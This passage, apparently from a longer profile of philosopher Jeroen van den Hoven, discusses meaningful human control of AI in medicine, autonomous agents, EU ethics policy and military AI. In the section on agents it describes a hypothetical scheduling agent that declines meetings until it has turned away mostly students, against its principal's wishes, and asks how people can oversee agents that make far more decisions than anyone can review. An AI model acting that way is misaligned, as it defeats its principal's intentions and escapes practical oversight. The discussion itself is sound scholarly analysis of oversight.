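A carmaker could accept liability for every crash without making any crash less likely, and a well-tested shuttle might injure someone in a freak accident for which nobody deserves blame. Baum and colleagues therefore prefer the term "control gap", and say the main task is to build systems whose risks are morally acceptable, regardless of who would be to blame for a harm.

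Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly anticipated this. They write that tracing is meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to find a culprit afterwards. People who expect to answer for a system have a motive to make it safe, but that doesn't guarantee it will be safe. Designers should therefore check how risky a system is separately from who is responsible for it.

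Blame is only one kind of responsibility. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio point out that a doctor who loses control over an AI system may be unable to justify a decision to her patient or live up to her professional standards, even when the treatment works.

### Can anyone measure it?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to moral reasons, but they say that how responsive it must be depends on the context. Suppose the partly automated car stops for 9,990 of 10,000 simulated pedestrians. We can't tell from their definition whether that is enough, or whether the simulation included the right pedestrians. Tracing is hard to measure too, because it depends on what people understand and what they feel responsible for.

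Later work has made the account more practical. In 2023 Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, including van den Hoven, proposed four properties that developers could aim for:

- The developers define the morally significant situations in which the system may operate.
- The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other.
- A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
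- Explicit links connect the AI's actions to people who are aware of their responsibility.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) turns the matching of responsibility and control into a check an organisation can make before anything goes wrong. The organisation checks whether the responsible person has the authority to halt the action, access to the relevant information, the tools to change the action, and enough time. If not, it can move the responsibility to someone who does. The 2026 work also describes a study that applied tracking and tracing by interviewing 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features. Interviews can reveal whether drivers misunderstand a car's limits, but not how quickly they would brake.

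The *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), which van den Hoven edited with Mecacci, Santoni de Sio and others, examines the concept from the perspective of several disciplines and in different fields of application. Designers now have better questions to ask about human control, but researchers are still some way from agreeing on a test for it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio reviewed proposals for medicine and found that one gave no concrete guidance on assessing whether clinicians control a particular system, while another did not specify the conditions for control.

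### When a doctor can't overrule the machine

A person may have the authority, the training and a working override button and still be unable to use the button responsibly. Van den Hoven first made this argument in 1998 about what he calls artificial epistemic niches, which are workplaces where people get much of the knowledge they need for a task through a particular technology.

*Physicians' Professional Role in Clinical Care* (Pozzi and van den Hoven, 2023) mentions an AI system that predicts circulatory failure in intensive care. Suppose it warns a doctor that a patient's circulation is about to fail, but the patient looks stable to her. Both treating the patient and waiting carry risks.

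The system is arguably the best support available, so she has a moral reason to follow it and would need solid independent grounds to depart from it. But she can't see how it reached its prediction, and she may not have time to check the prediction by other means. If she ignores the warning, she takes a moral risk that she can't justify at that moment. She therefore has to comply, and in van den Hoven's view she has in effect become a component of the system.

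In *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) describe dependence on a system as harmful when a professional can't critically assess an output on the spot and, for that reason, has a moral obligation to comply with it. Relying on a system does not by itself make dependence harmful.

The argument is strongest when the doctor can find out little for herself. She may have information that the system lacks, such as that a sensor has slipped, which would give her an independent reason to overrule it. She may also have more time than the argument assumes. Stephanie Hyland and colleagues, who developed the system for predicting circulatory failure, reported in 2020 that it predicted 90% of failures in their test data, and 82% more than two hours ahead. Two hours is often long enough to examine a patient and order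 a test. The doctor depends on the system most when a warning comes late and without reasons.

Following the warning is also a moral risk, because unnecessary treatment can harm the patient. If the doctor can't assess the warning, her justification for following it is the evidence that other people gathered when they tested the system and brought it into the hospital, so much of the responsibility is theirs. Pozzi and van den Hoven give designers a second-order responsibility to create a workplace in which doctors can meet their own responsibilities. Designers might, for instance, show which measurements set off the warning. Doctors share this duty, much as a pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do. But a junior doctor has little power over what her hospital buys, so the duty must fall more heavily on those who have that power.

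### Agents that work for hours

The doctor at least has a particular recommendation in front of her. An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps of its own and may leave no such point for a human to decide. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that in March 2025 models had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person about an hour. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of task that models can complete half the time has been doubling every four months, and that METR has now added tasks that take people far longer than those it started with.

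Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles a professor's correspondence. It deals with dozens of messages an hour, and each time it declines a meeting it has a decent reason, such as a full diary. But students tend to ask at short notice, so by the end of the week it has turned away mostly students. The professor would never have approved of that pattern, but could not have spotted it from any single refusal.

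The professor accepts that her students may blame her, so this agent meets the tracing condition if being "in a position to understand" what it does only means that she could read its log. But at 30 messages an hour, the agent makes 1,200 decisions in a 40-hour week, and reading them all would defeat the purpose of having it. The condition is too easy to meet unless being in a position to understand includes having the time and a usable summary.

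A person may still understand an agent well enough to answer for it without predicting every step, if she knows that it fails at half of its longest tasks and limits the damage it can do when it fails. Baum and colleagues propose that she specify beforehand the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she would inspect the pattern of its actions and revise these terms. Because she had the chance to take precautions, she would have to answer for the outcome even if she was not at fault.

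This could plausibly meet the tracing condition, but only if the agent follows her terms and she notices when they are inadequate. The refused students show how hard it is to anticipate what will matter. Models are also weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. A high score on software tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can be trusted to weigh a student's request against a journalist's.

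Records matter more when several people and agents share the work. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) calls for evidence of who controlled each part of a workflow, what they could know, and when they could have intervened. It also calls for rules on how oversight duties change when someone updates an agent or connects it to new tools. If the length of task that agents can handle keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold in a year. A professor who learned her agent's limits last winter would then have to learn its successor's limits before she could take responsibility for its successor's work.

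## What has he asked governments and international bodies to do about AI?

Van den Hoven wants governments to set the terms on which companies develop AI, to inspect and certify AI systems, and to keep people responsible for what armed forces do with them. A parliament has more influence over the companies that build AI agents than a professor who has to relearn her agent's limits every year. He has argued for these measures in speeches and interviews, but mostly in texts he co-wrote as a committee member.

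### The dangers he named in 2023

In November 2023 van den Hoven told a round table at the European Parliament that AI's familiar problems, such as bias and weak data protection, had already been written about extensively and fell within the scope of the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating. He wanted to discuss deeper problems, including the damage to human responsibility.

His first worry was that people may lose trust in journalism, science and politics, and that this trust may be extremely hard to restore. He said that a chatbot only imitates the way people describe the world, and that if its description is true, that is a "happy coincidence". This was a fair criticism of the early chatbots. Companies have since trained models heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so accuracy has become a goal in those fields. But a computer can't check most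 of the claims in an election leaflet that way, so his worry about public debate remains.

If people can't tell true and relevant information from rubbish, democratic debate suffers too. Van den Hoven thinks Europe has to defend itself against disinformation and bots, but he also wants it to experiment with AI that helps citizens deliberate. In *The EU has let market thinking prevail for too long*, a 2022 interview with TU Delft's newspaper Delta, he asked why people who already have public schools and libraries don't exchange information on platforms they have created democratically.

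He also warned about systems that seem to know people better than they know themselves. Suppose a probation officer uses software that rates a man as likely to reoffend. She may trust the rating so much that nothing he tells her about his plans can change her mind. Van den Hoven's objection would hold even if the rating were accurate. He argues that respecting a person includes trying to see their life from their own point of view, and that nobody can know a whole person from data. A more accurate system might make the problem worse, because the officer would have more reason to defer to it. In September 2026 the EGE took up a related issue and, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), asked the EU to strengthen protection for brain data and for what others infer from it.

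### Why he doesn't leave it to the companies

Van den Hoven cites social media as evidence. He said the companies left society with harms such as disinformation and kept the profits for themselves and their shareholders. He thought it was probably naive to expect anything else from firms driven by quarterly revenues. Trust and tolerance don't appear in spreadsheets, but people discover how much work it takes to restore them. He added that one or two corporate ethics committees would neither repair the damage nor prevent the next disaster.

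He concluded that democratic politics must regain its primacy. He admitted that this will be very difficult at such a late stage, partly because people find it hard to leave a platform that everyone else uses.

The argument is a good reason not to rely on companies' goodwill, but it doesn't show that governments will do better. The Dutch smart meter, for example, was a government plan. Van den Hoven's safeguard is that fundamental rights also limit governments, and a senator did appeal to those rights in the meter case.

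### His years on the European Group on Ethics

The EGE, which dates from 1991, advises the President of the European Commission and the other commissioners on ethical questions raised by science or technology. Its members include lawyers, scientists and philosophers. The President chooses them for fixed terms, which last three years under the current rules, according to Frischhut (2021), a professor of EU law.

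Van den Hoven first served in the group the Commission appointed in March 2017. That term ended in spring 2021, and the EU then had no ethics group until February 2022. He told Delta he had no idea why. He returned for the 2022–2025 mandate, as the European Group on Ethics' *EGE Presentation EASSH* confirms.

It is harder to confirm that he serves in the mandate that began in 2025. His WHO profile lists him as a "permanent member", but the profile is undated and the EGE has no permanent seats. TU Delft lists a 2026 article on justice in the green transition among his work, which suggests that he does serve, since the EGE issued an opinion on that subject in February 2026. The group had 11 members by then, according to EU Reporter's *European Group on Ethics publishes opinion on how a just green transition* (2026).

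### The 2018 statement

On 9 March 2018 the European Group on Ethics published its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*. Van den Hoven was the statement's sole rapporteur, the member who prepares the text for the others. All 15 members adopted it as their collective opinion, so its claims aren't his alone, and they don't bind the European Commission. He told Delta that members can record a minority view in a footnote, but nobody did so in this statement.

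The group put "autonomous" in quotation marks whenever it applied the word to machines. In philosophy, autonomy is a person's capacity to choose the rules and goals they live by. A self-driving car may cross a city without help, but it doesn't decide whether the trip is worth making. The group accepted that engineers use the word for a high degree of automation, but thought this use misleading because autonomy in the original sense is part of human dignity.

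The group concluded from this that no artefact, however advanced, can be autonomous in the moral sense or have the moral standing of a person. Its argument doesn't support the words "however advanced", because the group said that autonomy typically involves self-awareness and acting on reasons and values but didn't explain why no future machine could have these.

The group also held that nobody can shift moral responsibility to a machine. It used "responsibility" broadly, to include owing someone an explanation, paying for damage, deserving praise or blame, and having duties that come with a role. If a hospital's software recommends the wrong treatment, the patient can still hold people responsible in all these ways. But the group didn't think adding a person to the system was enough. It asked whether people would become "moral crumple zones", present only to absorb liability, as the front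 of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

Public debate about self-driving cars has often centred on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must choose who dies. A car that can't stop, for example, might have to hit either one pedestrian or five. The group thought this focus too narrow, because it encourages people to count lives and ignore the design decisions that led to the emergency, such as how fast the car may go near a crossing and how well its sensors must work in the rain. The group also questioned what designers can learn from surveys of people's choices in such cases, as van den Hoven does with surveys about online tracking. The trolley problem has some use, because an engineer may still have to decide what a car does when a crash is unavoidable, but the earlier decisions affect far more journeys.

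The statement ends with nine principles, which the group based on the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

| Principle | What the group asked for |
|---|---|
| Human dignity | Limits on how algorithms classify people, and honesty about whether someone is dealing with a machine |
| Autonomy | Freedom to choose whether, when and how to delegate a decision, and the means to intervene |
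| Responsibility | AI that serves social and environmental goods chosen through democratic deliberation, with precautions against misuse |
| Justice, equity and solidarity | Early detection of discriminatory bias, and a fair share of AI's benefits within and between societies |
| Democracy | Public debate on the main decisions about regulation, and protection for differing ideas of the good life |
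| Rule of law and accountability | Clear liability for damage, and access to redress and a fair trial |
| Security, safety, bodily and mental integrity | Strict testing before release, covering physical safety, reliability, hacking and emotional safety |
| Data protection and privacy | Informed consent to the use of data, and freedom from surveillance |
| Sustainability | Priority for environmental protection, for the sake of future generations |

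The group's remarks on solidarity are less familiar today than the rest. It warned that detailed data about individuals puts pressure on social insurance. People who learn that they are unlikely to fall ill may not want to share costs with people at higher risk. Under privacy, the group suggested considering a right to meaningful human contact and a right not to be "profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged". It didn't rank the nine principles, so conflicts like the bank's between fairness and privacy remain unresolved.

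### From the statement to the AI Act

On the day the statement appeared, the Commission announced a new expert group on AI to draft ethics guidelines that built on the EGE's work. TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called the statement the "cornerstone" of those guidelines, but the university was describing its own professor's work, and the guidelines had not yet been written.

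The High-Level Expert Group published its guidelines in April 2019. It cited the EGE's nine principles and said it built on them, but reorganised them into four principles and seven requirements, such as human oversight and transparency. The AI Act of 2024 refers to the seven requirements in a recital, an explanatory passage that doesn't itself impose duties. The documented link between the EGE's statement and the Act is therefore indirect, through the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines.

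Other similarities are weaker evidence of influence. The Act bans some forms of social scoring, which the EGE compared to a caste system, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, as the EGE wanted. But many organisations were publishing principles for AI by 2018, and the EGE listed several of them, including the engineers' association IEEE and the Future of Life Institute. Legislators could have taken these ideas from many places.

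Only part of the Act applies in late 2026. The original bans, including the one on social scoring, have applied since February 2025. Companies that make general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, companies have had to make sure people know they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious.

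The duties closest to van den Hoven's work, such as human oversight of systems that screen job applicants, were originally due to take effect in August 2026 as well. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone them. The head of the Commission's AI Office presented the package to a European Parliament working group.

In 2018 van den Hoven also called for governments to inspect and certify AI, as they do with food and aviation. Aviation is the closer comparison. An inspector can test milk for known contaminants, but an AI system that passes a test today may behave differently after an update or in a new setting. Aviation authorities approve an aircraft for particular kinds of use, keep collecting reports of faults, and can ground it later. A certificate for AI would be of little use without similar conditions.

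Van den Hoven also belonged to the expert group behind the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health, which recommends that people stay in control of medical decisions.

### Can ethics statements delay the law?

A company or government that publishes ethical principles can appear to act while putting off rules that would burden it. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the High-Level Expert Group, made this complaint in 2019 about the group's own guidelines, which he called "ethics washing". He objected that the group had removed the "red lines" he had helped to draft. Van den Hoven told Delta that some of the ethics committees that companies and governments set up may be a marketing ploy, though others are genuine.

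The EGE described its principles as a first step towards global standards and legislation, and asked the Commission to find out which existing laws could deal with the problems and whether Europe needed new ones. It also warned that uneven rules could lead to "ethics shopping", in which developers move to regions with lower standards.

In his 2023 speech, van den Hoven added that ethics has to be present at the right time and place and in the right format to make a difference. If Europeans don't apply their ethics to AI effectively, he said, others may do it for them "self-servingly". He wanted people to design for human rights and democracy explicitly and demonstrably, which a company can't do just by publishing a list of values.

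This answers the charge that the EGE wanted ethics instead of law, but the charge of delay is partly fair. The EGE set no deadline and didn't ask for a specific ban, even on social scoring. The AI Act came six years later. Some of that time was useful, because a law written in 2018 would probably have included little about general-purpose models, which legislators added to the Act during the negotiations.

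### Responsible by design in the military

The AI Act doesn't cover systems exclusively for military use. In 2023 the Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) to advise governments on such systems. Van den Hoven was one of 17 commissioners under Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, and one of five members of the drafting committee. The chair and commissioners share responsibility for GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025).

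The commission uses "responsibility by design" to mean that developers and armed forces should build ethical and legal compliance into a system from the earliest stage, maintain it throughout the system's life, and organise the surrounding institutions to support it. This is close to van den Hoven's approach, and the commission cites the Delft Handbook and his work with Aizenberg at the start of its recommendations.

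Suppose an army buys software that recommends targets. The commission would advise the army to involve lawyers and ethicists from the planning stage, write down who is responsible for what, keep records of the training data and of each point where a person intervened, and report malfunctions so that other units could learn from them. But the commission also says that legal considerations in the design can't guarantee accuracy, and that AI-assisted targeting has repeatedly misclassified civilians.

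It sets out three guiding principles:

- Military AI must comply with international law, guided by widely shared ethical principles.
- Developers must follow a structured process of design and testing that leaves ultimate responsibility for critical decisions with human operators.
- Institutions must give the people involved the training and tools to make informed decisions.

The second principle could create the crumple zones the EGE had warned about if "operators" means only the soldiers using the system. Elsewhere the commission describes responsibility as shared across the system's life, and warns against leaving risks to end users who may be unable to fix them. The principle is easier to defend if designers and commanders are also responsible for their part.

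Its five core recommendations are that states base military AI on ethics and international law, keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, set up a permanent international dialogue, and create a network of experts to share knowledge.

The nuclear recommendation is the most definite limit. The commission wants states to agree to it "at a legally binding level", but says they could pursue it through either an international agreement or national policy declarations. A government can usually withdraw a policy declaration when it likes. According to the commission, France, China, Russia, Britain and the United States have already made some commitment of this kind.

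The limit applies only to the decision to authorise a nuclear weapon's use. Suppose an AI system warns a president of incoming missiles, and she has ten minutes to respond. She makes the decision, but she may be no more able to check the warning than the doctor in intensive care. Van den Hoven's argument about dependence suggests that governments would also have to control how AI contributes to such warnings.

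### How states responded at A Coruña

The third summit on responsible military AI met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. In its outcome document, REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, the signatories took note of the commission's report and called for a "responsible by design" approach from planning to decommissioning. But *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, finds that the document includes only two of the commission's five core recommendations, those on law and ethics and on national policies, and omits the nuclear limit.

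The document isn't binding, and fewer states supported it than its predecessors. In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) reported for Reuters that 35 of the 85 countries present signed it that day, and that the United States and China did not. A later list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, compared with 63 for the 2024 document. Delegates told Waldersee that tensions between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document.

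According to Just Security, China rejected the 2024 document mainly because of its language on human involvement in nuclear decisions. The 2026 document left out the nuclear limit, but China didn't sign it either. Britain, France and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, did. RSIS attributes the omission to nuclear-armed states not wanting conditions on how they deploy their arsenals, and notes that all of them voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear risk.

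The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. National declarations don't solve this problem, since each binds at most the state that makes it. A treaty could reduce it, but only if rival states joined and could verify each other's compliance.
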